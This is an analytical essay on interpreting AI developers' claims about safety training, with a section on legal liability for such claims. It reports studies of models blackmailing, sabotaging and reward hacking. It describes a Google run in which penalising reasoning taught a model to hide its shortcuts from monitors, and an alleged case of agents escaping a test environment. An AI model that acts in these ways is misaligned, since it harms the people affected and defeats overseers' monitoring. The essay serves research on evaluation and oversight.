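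These figures can't isolate the effect of deliberative alignment. OpenAI trained o1 to reason using large-scale reinforcement learning, and reasoning before answering might by itself help a model handle difficult requests better. The card also says that o1 "inherits our earlier safety mitigations", including training to refuse harmful requests. This seems to conflict with the post, which describes the method as starting from a model with no safety training. Perhaps OpenAI added the older refusal examples afterwards. Readers can't tell how much of o1's behavior comes from deliberative alignment and how much from the earlier mitigations. The post compares o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all of which differ from o1 in much more than their safety training.

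OpenAI makes a more specific claim elsewhere in the o1 card. It used examples of conflicting instructions to train o1 to follow OpenAI's instructions over those of businesses that build products on the model, and those businesses' instructions over users'. In a test where OpenAI instructed the model not to give away the answer to a math problem, o1 resisted users' tricks 95% of the time and GPT-4o 33%. OpenAI also reports that o1 did worse than GPT-4o, resisting 70% of the time against 82%, when OpenAI's instructions forbade a certain phrase and a business's instructions were designed to trick the model into writing it.

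The comparison still involves two different models, and OpenAI doesn't give the number of examples. But the tests measure the specific behavior the training was meant to produce, so they are better evidence of its effect than a general safety score would be.

### Experiments and released models in *Teaching Claude Why*

Anthropic gives more numbers than OpenAI does, but most of them come from experiments. This makes it easy to attach an experimental result to a released model. Kutasov and colleagues report the following results for models they trained only for research:

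| What the researchers added | Misbehavior in tests |
|---|---|
| About 30 million tokens of conversations in which the model resists temptation | Fell from 22% to 15% |
| About 85 million tokens of similar conversations in which it also explains its values | About 1% |
| About 3 million tokens of advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | About 1% |
| The same kind of advice, without a final rewriting step | 19% |
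| Documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems | Blackmail fell from 65% to 19% |

In a separate experiment, described in the shorter version of the post, Kutasov and colleagues ran a scaled-down version of Anthropic's usual training on a small model. Misbehavior fell only slightly and soon leveled off. They concluded from this that the problem arose because the existing training was failing to discourage bad behavior the model had picked up in pretraining.

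What they say about released models is different:

| Released model | Relevant training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Mostly ordinary chats, with no use of software tools | Blackmail in up to 96% of trials |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Included imitations of the test | Blackmail rate near zero |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Included imitations of the test | No blackmail |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Included the recommended techniques, in undisclosed amounts | No misbehavior in these tests |

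The percentages in the two tables don't have a common baseline. The 22% is an average for Claude Sonnet 4 over three tests (blackmail, research sabotage, and framing someone for a crime). The 65% covers blackmail alone, in an experimental model. The 96% is the highest blackmail rate that Anthropic mentions for Opus 4. No experiment showed that documents and stories cut Claude's blackmail rate from 96% to zero.

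The experiments also show that the amount of training data is worth knowing but isn't enough to determine its effect. The advice conversations did about as well as a set of test-like conversations 28 times larger. Their success depended heavily on having Claude rewrite each answer with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Without that step, the misbehavior rate was 19 times higher. The statement "We trained Claude to give advice on ethical dilemmas" and a reported token count could both be accurate with or without the rewriting.

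Kutasov and colleagues make one claim about effects on Claude itself. They say that documents, high-quality example answers and varied reinforcement learning tasks all "contribute to reducing Claude's misalignment rate" in tests unlike the training data. Their experiments make this plausible, since each ingredient helped when they added it to a research model. But the sentence gives no figure for any of the three, and "contribute" would be true even of a very small improvement.

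They write that they don't claim or believe that these methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. They also found that Opus 4.5 still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and when asked what it believes itself, which suggests that it hadn't fully taken on the character Anthropic was trying to teach.

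With these details, it is possible to compare the claims by how specific they are:

| Training | Released models named | Stage | Amount | Effect of this training alone on a released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberative alignment | "o-series models" | Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | Not given | Not isolated |
| OpenAI's ranking of instructions | o1 | Training on examples of conflicts | Not given | Not isolated, but tested directly |
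| Anthropic's recommended techniques | Every production model from Opus 4.5 onward | Document training, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Given for experiments only | Not isolated |

Both developers are fairly open about the stage of training at which they used a method. Neither says how much they used it in any of these cases, although a rough figure would reveal little about how to copy the method.

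### Inoculation prompting "in production"

A claim of use often becomes stronger as other people repeat it. Inoculation prompting is a method for dealing with flawed training data, in which the developer adds a request for the bad behavior to the training prompts and leaves it out when people use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that learns to program from solutions that cheat on the tests. If the training prompts ask for code rigged to pass, the model is less likely to learn cheating as its normal behavior, and more likely to write a proper solution when later prompts don't ask for cheating.

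Wichers and colleagues tried this in four settings, and in each it reduced the bad behavior without much loss of the skill they wanted to teach. But in some cases the trained model became more likely to comply with harmful requests, and in some cases longer training weakened the benefit.

All four settings used supervised fine-tuning. The researchers left reinforcement learning, where reward hacking is a particular problem, to future work. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites a later study by Wong and colleagues in which the method gave only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. It also cites evidence that part of the benefit comes from using any fixed prompt during training, whatever it asks for. Wichers and colleagues had found that irrelevant changes to the prompt helped much less than asking for the bad behavior.

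In 2026, a writer on an AI forum stated without hedging that Anthropic uses inoculation prompting in production, and argued that improving the method would therefore probably make Claude better aligned. This may well be right, but the sentence doesn't specify a model, stage or amount. Someone who read it after the 2025 paper would probably assume Claude had been given the same treatment the paper tested.

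The 2025 paper can't confirm the claim. It appeared on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, and two of its authors worked at Anthropic, but the research came from a fellowship program and several authors worked elsewhere. Its summary includes nothing about how Anthropic trains Claude. A company's name on a paper is evidence only that the company is interested in the method.

A system card is a better place to look, although its general description of training is unlikely to settle the matter. In the card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic says that it used "a variety of techniques including" reinforcement learning from human and AI feedback, which could cover inoculation prompting or almost anything else. A reader would need to check the more detailed sections, such as those on reward hacking and the review of training data, in this card and those for later models. If Anthropic says in one of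 these cards that it used the method, the reader should cite that sentence and the model it covers instead of the forum post.

Even if Anthropic's use of the method were confirmed, readers would still not know how well it works in Claude. If Anthropic used it in reinforcement learning, the partial protection that Wong and colleagues found would be a better guide than the results of Wichers and colleagues. If Anthropic used it only on a few tasks where it expected cheating, readers could infer little about the model as a whole from either study.

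### When the developer is wrong

Everything so far assumes that developers know how they trained their own models. They usually do, but training involves many teams and a very large number of tasks, and some mistakes go unnoticed for months.

Anthropic tries not to train on Claude's chain of thought. If the reward system has access to the reasoning, it may reward reasoning that looks good. The model could then learn to omit signs of bad intentions while keeping them, falsely reassuring anyone who monitors the reasoning. In December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to the Opus 4.5 system card to clarify that it had "continued our practice of refraining from training on the model's chain of thought."

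Anthropic later found that it had not always kept to this practice. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critical forum post, collects the company's own disclosures. In training Claude Mythos Preview, a technical error exposed the reasoning to the reward system in about 8% of episodes (individual attempts at a task). The same error had gone unnoticed in training Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and a separate, much smaller error had also affected Opus 4.6. Anthropic had also exposed the reasoning of an older model, Opus 4, apparently because it had not clearly decided whether to avoid doing so.

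None of these disclosures concerns Opus 4.5, so the statement in its card may be correct. But "continued our practice" can't mean that Anthropic had avoided this with every earlier model, since Opus 4 was an exception. Claims that a developer did not use something in training need as careful a reading as claims that it did.

People disagree about how much the larger error mattered. In the comments on the post, one reader pointed out that it affected only three areas, including office tasks and the use of a computer's graphical interface, and argued that success in these doesn't depend on what the model was thinking, so the reward wouldn't have changed. Another replied that a reward model meant to judge only the result might well still give a lower score to a model that wrote about cheating.

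A further comment says that the error affected 7.8% of episodes for Opus 4.7 and far fewer for Opus 4.8, with no significant effect on a test of covert sabotage. This suggests that the damage was small, but only weakly, because the two models probably differ in other ways.

As a low-effort check, the post suggests reading exactly what the reward system received in 100 randomly chosen episodes. If 8% of episodes have a fault, the chance that all 100 will be clean is about 1 in 4,000. The smaller error in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, so the same check would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it. A developer's statement about its training is therefore more credible if the developer also explains how it checked.

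Google has measured the effect of such an error in a small training run, where a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes the run, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's published safety report on the model. The run was "not part of any production model", so it isn't evidence that a released version of Gemini has the problem.

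Over the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of reward hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. The share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Google also did a comparable run in which the reward system had no access to the model's reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence in the first run. Google could truthfully have described the first run as "We penalized reward hacking in training", and most readers would have taken that to mean that the model cheated less.

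### Questions that would make the phrase informative

A reader who comes across "used in training" can look for answers to these questions in the developer's documents, or put them to the developer:

1. **What did the method do?** It may have supplied examples, filtered them, helped to write them or scored the model's answers.
2. **At which stage did the developer use it, and what training came afterwards?** Later training can weaken an earlier lesson.
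3. **Which released models received it?** A family name such as "Claude 4.5" or "the o-series" may cover models with different training.
4. **How much of the training did it affect?** The most useful answer gives the number of examples and their share of the data on the same subject. Mu and colleagues' safety data was 1% of the reward model's data but all of its data on unsafe requests.
5. **Did the developer also train the model on anything resembling the tests?** If so, a good score may not carry over to other situations.
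6. **What changed when the developer left the method out?** A comparison with an older model can't answer this, because too much else will have changed.
7. **How does the developer know that the training ran as described?** A random check of the training records would be a good answer, and so would a published correction.

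## What the law makes a developer answer for

Developers can usually decline to answer such questions. Once they publish a claim of use, though, US law can hold them responsible for it, and how far depends on the kind of statement. Imagine a company that trained three of its five released models with a method called X:

| Kind of statement | Example |
|---|---|
| False | "We trained all five models with X." |
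| Literally true but misleading | "We have trained released models with X", printed above results that X achieved only in experiments |
| Too vague to rely on | "We take an industry-leading approach to safety." |
| Silent | Nothing about X |

Most hedged claims of use are literally true, so a developer's legal risk depends mainly on whether they mislead anyone.

### The impression left on customers

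The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement on deception, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it would probably affect what the consumer does or buys.

The FTC repeated the test in its later *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* and explained that it considers the "net impression" an advertisement conveys. An advertisement can therefore be deceptive even if every sentence in it is true. The FTC looks more at what readers will infer from a claim than at the claim's weakest true reading. Under the 1983 statement, a claim can be deceptive if it would mislead a significant minority of reasonable consumers, even if most people would not be misled.

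A hedge protects a developer only if readers notice and understand it. According to the later policy, a company must disclose any qualification needed to prevent deception "prominently and unambiguously". A customer who read only the product announcement would miss a limitation stated in a paper's appendix. The phrase "a version of" is prominent enough, since it appears in the claim itself, but it is ambiguous, and few customers would take it as a warning that the published results may not apply to the product.

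When a company aims a claim at a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. Engineers would know that a guard in "shadow deployment" blocked nobody, but most customers wouldn't.

It would still be hard to bring a deception case over most claims of use. One obstacle is materiality, since few people choose a chatbot because its developer used rule-based rewards. The FTC does presume that express claims are material, because a company wouldn't make them unless it hoped to influence buyers, according to the trade magazine F&I and Showroom. The argument for materiality would be much stronger if a hospital had chosen a model because of a claim about its safeguards. The other obstacle is that the ban applies to commerce, and a court might treat a research paper as scientific speech instead of advertising, a protection the same sentence wouldn't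 have on a sales page.

### Half-truths and silence in securities law

Investors have separate protections under Rule 10b-5(b), which Manatt's *The Bounds of Silence* quotes. The rule applies to statements made in connection with buying or selling securities. It prohibits untrue statements of material fact, as well as leaving out a material fact if the omission makes "the statements made" misleading.

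The Supreme Court limited the second prohibition in Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners (2024). A Macquarie subsidiary stored fuel oil, and a new international shipping rule threatened demand for one heavy type. Moab, an investor, sued because Macquarie hadn't disclosed how much of its storage business depended on that type. Moab argued that Macquarie had broken a disclosure regulation and that the violation alone was enough to support the claim.

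The Court unanimously disagreed, ruling that the rule "covers half-truths, not pure omissions," as quoted in Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P*. In the Court's opinion, Sotomayor (2024) compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert.

Under this rule, investors can't sue a developer merely because it never explained how it trained a model. They might have a case if the developer told them that a method keeps its models safe but left out its own finding that the method had no effect. They would also have to show that the omission was material and that the developer knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about whether it was.

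Patterson Belknap's *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab* notes that, despite the ruling, companies can still be liable for pure omissions under another law, Section 11 of the Securities Act, which covers the documents a company files when it offers securities to the public. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can also enforce its own disclosure rules. But those rules help readers of safety research only where they require companies to disclose the missing information.

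### Vague praise and the Delphia case

Courts often dismiss legal claims over vague praise, known as puffery, because no reasonable investor would rely on it. "We are committed to world-class safety" is a typical example. The FTC similarly allows advertising that ordinary consumers don't take seriously.

The puffery defense covers fewer claims of use than it might seem to. "A version of X is part of our safety stack" is imprecise, but it is a factual claim rather than praise. It means that a particular thing exists and that the company uses it, and either could be false. "X informed our approach" is closer to puffery because it gives an investor so little to rely on.

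The SEC's case against Delphia, an investment adviser, concerned a technique that was missing altogether. Delphia had told the public it used artificial intelligence and its clients' data to help choose investments. In March 2024, the SEC announced that the firm didn't have the capabilities it had described. Delphia paid a $225,000 penalty to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings.

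The case is only a rough guide to how the law applies to AI developers. The SEC relied on laws that govern investment advisers, and a settlement doesn't bind courts in later cases. The facts were also unusually simple, because Delphia's claim was literally false. If Delphia had fed some clients' data into one small model that barely affected its investments, "we use your data" would have been literally true. The SEC would then have had to argue that the statement was misleading, which is harder, and most hedged claims of use would require that argument.

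### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, makes it illegal for a frontier developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about how it manages catastrophic risk, or about how much of that risk its frontier models pose. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that such a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.

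These definitions leave out many claims of use. The ban would clearly cover a false statement about a biological-weapons classifier on a frontier model, but not one about a method for making refusals less preachy. It is less clear whether the ban would cover a claim about training a model not to blackmail people, because the law's list includes extortion by a model acting without human oversight, but only where the harm could reach the catastrophic threshold. The same claim about a model trained with less computing power could fall outside the ban, however many people use the model.

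The law is stricter with large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following it. It is therefore worth checking where a claim of use appears. A company that promises in its framework to put a safeguard on every model above a certain risk level can face a penalty for leaving it off one. If the promise appears only in a blog post, the company has to answer for a misleading statement, but not for breaking its framework.

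The law exempts statements made in good faith if they were also reasonable in the circumstances. If a developer states that its reward system never had access to a model's reasoning, and a technical error makes this untrue, sincerity alone wouldn't protect the developer. Whether anyone had checked the training records, and how thoroughly, would also matter.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can seek it. For a company just over the revenue threshold, that is about 0.2% of annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also obey the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty section covers only large ones. According to a California Assembly analysis, lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption while amending the bill. The penalty section remains in the 2026 code, as reproduced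 in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025).

SB 53 also requires some disclosure, though not much about training. When a large developer releases a frontier model, it must summarize, in a system card or elsewhere, its assessments of catastrophic risk, the involvement of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under its framework. If it redacts something, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. But it doesn't have to list its safety training methods, so it can leave one out without marking a redaction.

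### Enforcement in 2026

In the most prominent California case of 2026, the state challenged a developer's statements about safeguards without relying mainly on SB 53. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's office sued OpenAI in November. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public" by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. According to the complaint, OpenAI had assured the public that it tested these models under strict control and constant oversight, but it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped the testing environment.

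The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition law and a public nuisance law. It doesn't cite SB 53, although plaintiffs can sometimes use the unfair competition law to enforce other statutes. The allegations are unproven and concern the supervision of experiments, not the use of a published method in a released model.

The state alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on its publicly released models but deliberately omits or removes them while experimenting with and training models. If so, "we use X in our released models" could be accurate, but readers would learn nothing from it about the models that attacked Hugging Face. They would be mistaken to read it as a statement about the company's general practice.

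### Three sentences, one set of facts

Return to the company that used X in three of its five models. Suppose it had tested one of the three with and without X, found no measurable difference, and published neither fact. It could describe its work in any of these ways:

| Sentence | Is it literally false? | Could it mislead? |
|---|---|---|
| "We use X in all our models" | Yes, since two models lack X | Yes, about both coverage and effect |
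| "A version of X is part of our safety stack" | No | Yes, especially beside X's good experimental results |
| "X informed our approach" | Only if X played no part in the company's decisions | Possibly, but this would be hard to prove |

"We use X in all our models" carries the most risk, because an investigator could disprove it with the training records of a single model. The FTC would have to show that the claim mattered to customers, but not that the company meant to deceive anyone. Investors would have to show that the company knew the claim was false or was reckless about whether it was true. SB 53 would apply only if X was supposed to reduce a catastrophic risk.

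The unpublished test is the most important evidence for judging the claim "A version of X is part of our safety stack". If the claim appeared beside a chart of X's success in experiments, a regulator could argue that readers would expect a similar benefit in the product and that the company knew this expectation was wrong. The company could reply that "part of" promises no particular effect. That reply would be weaker if the claim appeared in a sales brochure than if it appeared in a paper that clearly separated experiments from products.

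On the same facts, the claim "X informed our approach" would probably not lead to a case. The company could show that its engineers had read the research and used some of it, and a regulator would struggle to identify what false belief the claim had given customers or investors.

The half-truth rule also gives a company worried about lawsuits some reason not to run the ablations that readers most need. Before the company in the example tested X, it could sincerely believe that X helped. After the test, it knew a fact that it might have to disclose whenever it promoted X. This incentive is limited because the FTC expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before making them. But calling X "part of our safety stack" involves so few factual claims that a company could easily have a basis for all of them.

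### How liability can discourage detail

A more useful version of the second sentence might be: "We used X in reinforcement learning for three models, and it cut harmful answers from 6% to 2%." It answers most of the questions a reader would have, but a mistake about the stage, the number of models or either percentage would make it false. A lawyer reviewing the announcement could remove this risk by replacing the sentence with "X is part of our safety stack", or by deleting it.

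The Macquarie ruling gives a developer more reason to delete a claim. The law firm Labaton argues in *The Supreme Court's Macquarie Infrastructure Decision* that the ruling may encourage companies to stay silent on troubling subjects, since investors now need a statement to challenge.

Readers of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, debated whether the law's ban on misleading statements would have a similar effect. One commenter thought the penalty would do more good than harm if developers also had to publish enough detail about catastrophic risk, and believed that SB 53 probably required this. That argument works well for risk assessments, which large developers must summarize, but poorly for training methods, which they can omit.

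Legal risk gives developers little reason to leave out details that limit a claim. Phrases such as "in experiments on a small research model", "in shadow mode" and "we have not measured the effect on released models" make a claim narrower and less likely to mislead anyone. Fear of liability can explain why a developer left out the amount of training data or the size of an improvement, but it can't easily explain a missing limitation, since including it would usually have been safer.

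### Who could check

Unlike outside readers, regulators can demand internal records when they investigate, but it is less certain that they would understand them. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) reports that the state's Attorney General planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce California's new AI laws.

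Commentators disagree about how much checking SB 53 provides for. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, say the law lets companies design and disclose their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to verify them. The advocacy group ARI, in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), objects that the law has no mechanism for verifying that companies keep their commitments. ARI's critique is more accurate about routine checks, because the law lets the Attorney General sue over false statements but doesn't require anyone to inspect training records. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers dropped that requirement.

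Employees may be in a better position. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against staff who tell the Attorney General about a suspected violation, but it protects only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It might not cover an engineer who prepared the training data for X and knew that two models had never received it.

Outside auditors are the newest possibility. In September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They agreed to set up internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team would check those controls, an independent auditor or evaluator would assess whether they work, and a board committee at each company would oversee the arrangement.

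In December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX set a deadline for hiring auditors. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, quotes the White House as saying that the companies would "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026." The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, says the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

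The auditors would assess whether a company's controls detect dangerous capabilities or bad behavior while it trains a model, but they probably wouldn't check most claims about training methods. An auditor could find that the monitoring worked well without asking whether the company used deliberative alignment, on which models, or with what effect. Claims about classifier guards and activation probes are closer to what the auditors would assess, because a company may count these among its controls. A company's statement that it hired an independent auditor wouldn't mean that the auditor had confirmed anything the company published.

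Some evaluators may get closer to the training itself. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic said it can't publish all its safety information because some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. An evaluator with this access could examine that information and publish only a conclusion. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls on all frontier companies to let evaluators assess their training and safeguard practices. It also says that evaluators' pay should never depend on what they find.

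Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organizing this work around verifying or falsifying developers' own safety claims. Apollo studies models that might secretly work against their developers, so it has narrower claims in mind, but the same approach would suit claims that a method was used. A developer could give an evaluator a sentence naming the models trained with X, the stage and the measured effect, along with the supporting records. The evaluator could then publicly confirm the sentence without revealing how X works. An evaluator given only "X informed our approach" would have almost nothing to check.

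## How far to discount a vague claim, and how to restate it

An evaluator with access to a company's records could find out what "X informed our approach" means. Other readers have to decide how much to believe. Economists have studied a similar problem, in which a seller tells buyers the truth but not all of it. Their best-known answer is that buyers should assume the worst about what the seller left out.

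Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller of boxed apples who can't lie about the number in a box but can be vague. If the label promises "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by promising at least seven. If there is no label, they should conclude the box is empty. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman whose reports may be vague but never false, and calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

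For claims of use, this argument would make the weakest true reading the best estimate of what happened, and not just the minimum.

### The argument step by step

Suppose a developer has published a method called X. Readers who knew how the developer used X in its released models would give it credit as follows:

| How the developer uses X | Credit from a fully informed reader |
|---|---|
| As published | 10 points |
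| In a changed or minor form | 4 points |
| Not at all | 0 points |

The three cases are equally common. Any of these developers can truthfully write "X informed our approach", and can just as easily state the exact truth. Each wants as much credit as possible.

1. If every developer wrote the vague sentence, readers could only give it the average credit, about 4.7 points. A developer that uses X as published would get 10 by saying so, so it does.
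2. Readers now know that the vague sentence comes only from developers that changed X or don't use it, and they lower its credit to 2 points. A developer with a changed version would get 4 by saying so, so it does too.
3. Only developers that don't use X are left writing the vague sentence, and readers give it no credit.

Economists call this process unraveling. It stops one step earlier for "We use a version of X", because that would be false if the developer didn't use X at all. Readers would conclude that the developer uses X in a changed or minor form.

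The argument doesn't depend on competition. Grossman's seller can't mislead buyers who reason correctly, even though it is a monopolist and they deal with it only once, which should be the easiest conditions for misleading them.

### When the argument fails

Grossman and Milgrom assume that exact statements cost nothing to make and that buyers know the seller has the information. Later researchers dropped these assumptions one at a time. Robert Verrecchia studied costly disclosure in 1983. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers two theories of why managers withhold information even when releasing it wouldn't reduce their firms' earnings. In the better-known theory, investors can't be sure that the manager has the information. *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023) analyzes both costly disclosure and this uncertainty, and finds that in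 each case managers disclose only news that is good enough.

The example changes if competitors learn from exact statements. Suppose a developer loses 5 points this way when it makes one. A developer that uses X as published still does better by being exact, because it ends up with 5 points and would get at most 4.7 by staying vague. A developer that uses a changed version would end up with −1 by being exact, so it stays vague. Readers can no longer distinguish it from a developer that doesn't use X, so they should give the vague sentence 2 points. If the loss is 9 points, all the developers stay vague, and readers learn nothing from the sentence.

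Now suppose again that authors lose nothing by making exact statements, but half of them don't know how their company used X and so can write only the vague sentence. Of 300 authors, with 100 in each case, the vague sentence comes from the 150 who don't know and the 50 who know that their company doesn't use X. A quarter of these 200 authors work at companies that use X exactly as published. The sentence deserves 3.5 points, so giving it none would be a large mistake.

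### Which conditions hold for AI developers

Developers have good reason not to lie, partly because a false claim can bring legal trouble. But outsiders often can't check their claims. Grossman mentions a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which patients can't verify. A precise claim about training is clearer but almost as hard to check. If readers don't fully believe it, the developer gains less by making it.

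Grossman suggests that a seller whose quality is hard to describe can offer a warranty against something buyers can observe, such as a car breaking down. Anthropic's jailbreak bounties work a little like a warranty, because the company pays when a guard fails and so pays more if the guard is weak. The bounties are fairly weak evidence that a guard works, though, because $35,000 is a small sum for a company of Anthropic's size.

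Disclosure clearly has costs for AI developers, and some authors clearly don't know the details. Neither is equally true of every detail, so it makes more sense to judge each missing detail separately than to choose one level of skepticism for a whole document. These are rough judgments for some common cases:

| Missing detail | Cost of stating it | Would the author know? | What its absence suggests |
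|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a guard blocked answers or ran in shadow mode | Very low | Yes, if the author ran the test | A fair chance that it ran in shadow mode |
| Which released models received a method | Usually low | Often, for a system card; less often, for a research paper | Possibly not all of them |
| The method's effect on a released model | Low, once someone has measured it | Only if someone ran an ablation | Nobody measured it, or the effect was unimpressive |
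| The amount of training data | Moderate | Often | Little |
| What a classifier looks for | High | Yes | Almost nothing |

An omission is also weaker evidence of a bad result when the document is short. In a variant of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a few facts, so the salesman reports the most favorable ones. The buyer should then assume that each unreported fact is no better than the weakest reported one, which is much milder than assuming the worst. A result missing from a one-page announcement may just have been less impressive than the results included. Lack of space is a less likely explanation when a 200-page system card omits the same result.

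### Whether readers are skeptical enough

Many people don't reason as Grossman's buyers do. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a game in which a sender with private information could disclose it or stay silent. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. On average, they correctly predicted how receivers would react. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback.

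*Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021) tested vague statements, which are closer to hedged claims of use. In Munich, 158 people each played 15 rounds as either a sender or a receiver. In each round, the sender saw a random whole number from 0 to 5 and sent a message about it, and the receiver guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate.

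About half of the participants played a version in which senders could give any range that included the true number. After the first five rounds, the most common message from senders with a 2 was "between 2 and 5". A skeptical receiver should answer 2, because a sender with a 3 would have said "between 3 and 5". A receiver who takes the message at face value will choose the middle, 3.5.

To compare different messages, Deversi and colleagues put every guess on a scale from 0, the bottom of the message's range, to 1, the top. They treated silence as the full range from 0 to 5. The average guess was about 0.25, while the true numbers averaged 0.13. Few receivers were near the average. Guesses clustered at 0, from people who were fully skeptical, and at 0.5, from people who took the message at face value. The researchers classified 57% of receivers across the experiment as sophisticated, meaning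 they chose the exact middle in fewer than 15% of the rounds in which the sender was vague or silent.

Everyone learned the true number after each round, which helped receivers guess more accurately. Their average guess fell from 0.32 in the first five rounds to 0.19 in the last five, which was still too high. People who read claims of use rarely get such feedback. Someone who assumed in 2024 that "part of our safety stack" meant a large part has probably never found out whether that was right.

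The experiment also gives a reason not to assume the worst about a vague claim. The true numbers averaged 0.13 rather than 0, because some senders didn't use vagueness to their advantage. A receiver who always guessed the bottom of the range would have done well but would have been slightly too low on average. Developers have more reasons to be vague than these senders had, including secrecy and ignorance, so assuming the worst about them would probably lead to larger mistakes.

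### Misleading people with true statements

Some vagueness is meant to mislead. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines paltering as actively using truthful statements to give a misleading impression. It differs from lying because every statement is true, and from omission because the speaker says something to create the false belief. A developer would be paltering if it advertised X's experimental results to suggest a benefit that it knew its released models didn't get.

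The research consisted of two pilot studies and six experiments, with more than 1,750 participants, according to Time. The researchers found that paltering was common in negotiations. In one study, 52% of experienced negotiators taking an executive course at Harvard Business School admitted to it, the NZ Herald reported. Participants also considered it more ethical than lying outright. In an earlier working paper on the research, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2014) reported that paltering can help negotiators get a better deal.

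This research is limited as evidence about AI developers because negotiators bargain with one person over money, whereas a safety paper has many authors and reviewers and no direct sale at stake. There is also a question about where the data in each study came from. Many Co-Authors' *Living #49* has a table on this, including whether Francesca Gino, one of the paper's five authors, helped collect the data. A listing there is not a finding against a paper, but readers should check the table before relying on a particular experiment.

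The survey result is still a useful warning about literally true claims. If about half of a group of experienced professionals admit to misleading people with true statements, a sentence's accuracy is poor evidence that its author wanted readers to understand the facts. It isn't evidence that the author meant to mislead them either, since honest authors also write accurate sentences. Readers can usually avoid the question of motive by estimating how likely the developer would have been to write the sentence in each possible situation.

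### An illustrative calculation

Bayes' rule turns such estimates into a probability. A reader starts with a probability for each situation, multiplies it by the chance that the developer would write the sentence in that situation, and scales the results so they add up to 1. The figures below are invented.

| How the developer uses X | Probability before reading | Chance of writing "We use a version of X" | Product | Probability after reading |
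|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.060 | 0.19 |
| In a changed or minor form | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.240 | 0.76 |
| Not at all | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.05 |

The products add up to 0.315, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. The chance in the bottom row isn't zero, because an author can be mistaken or use "version" very loosely.

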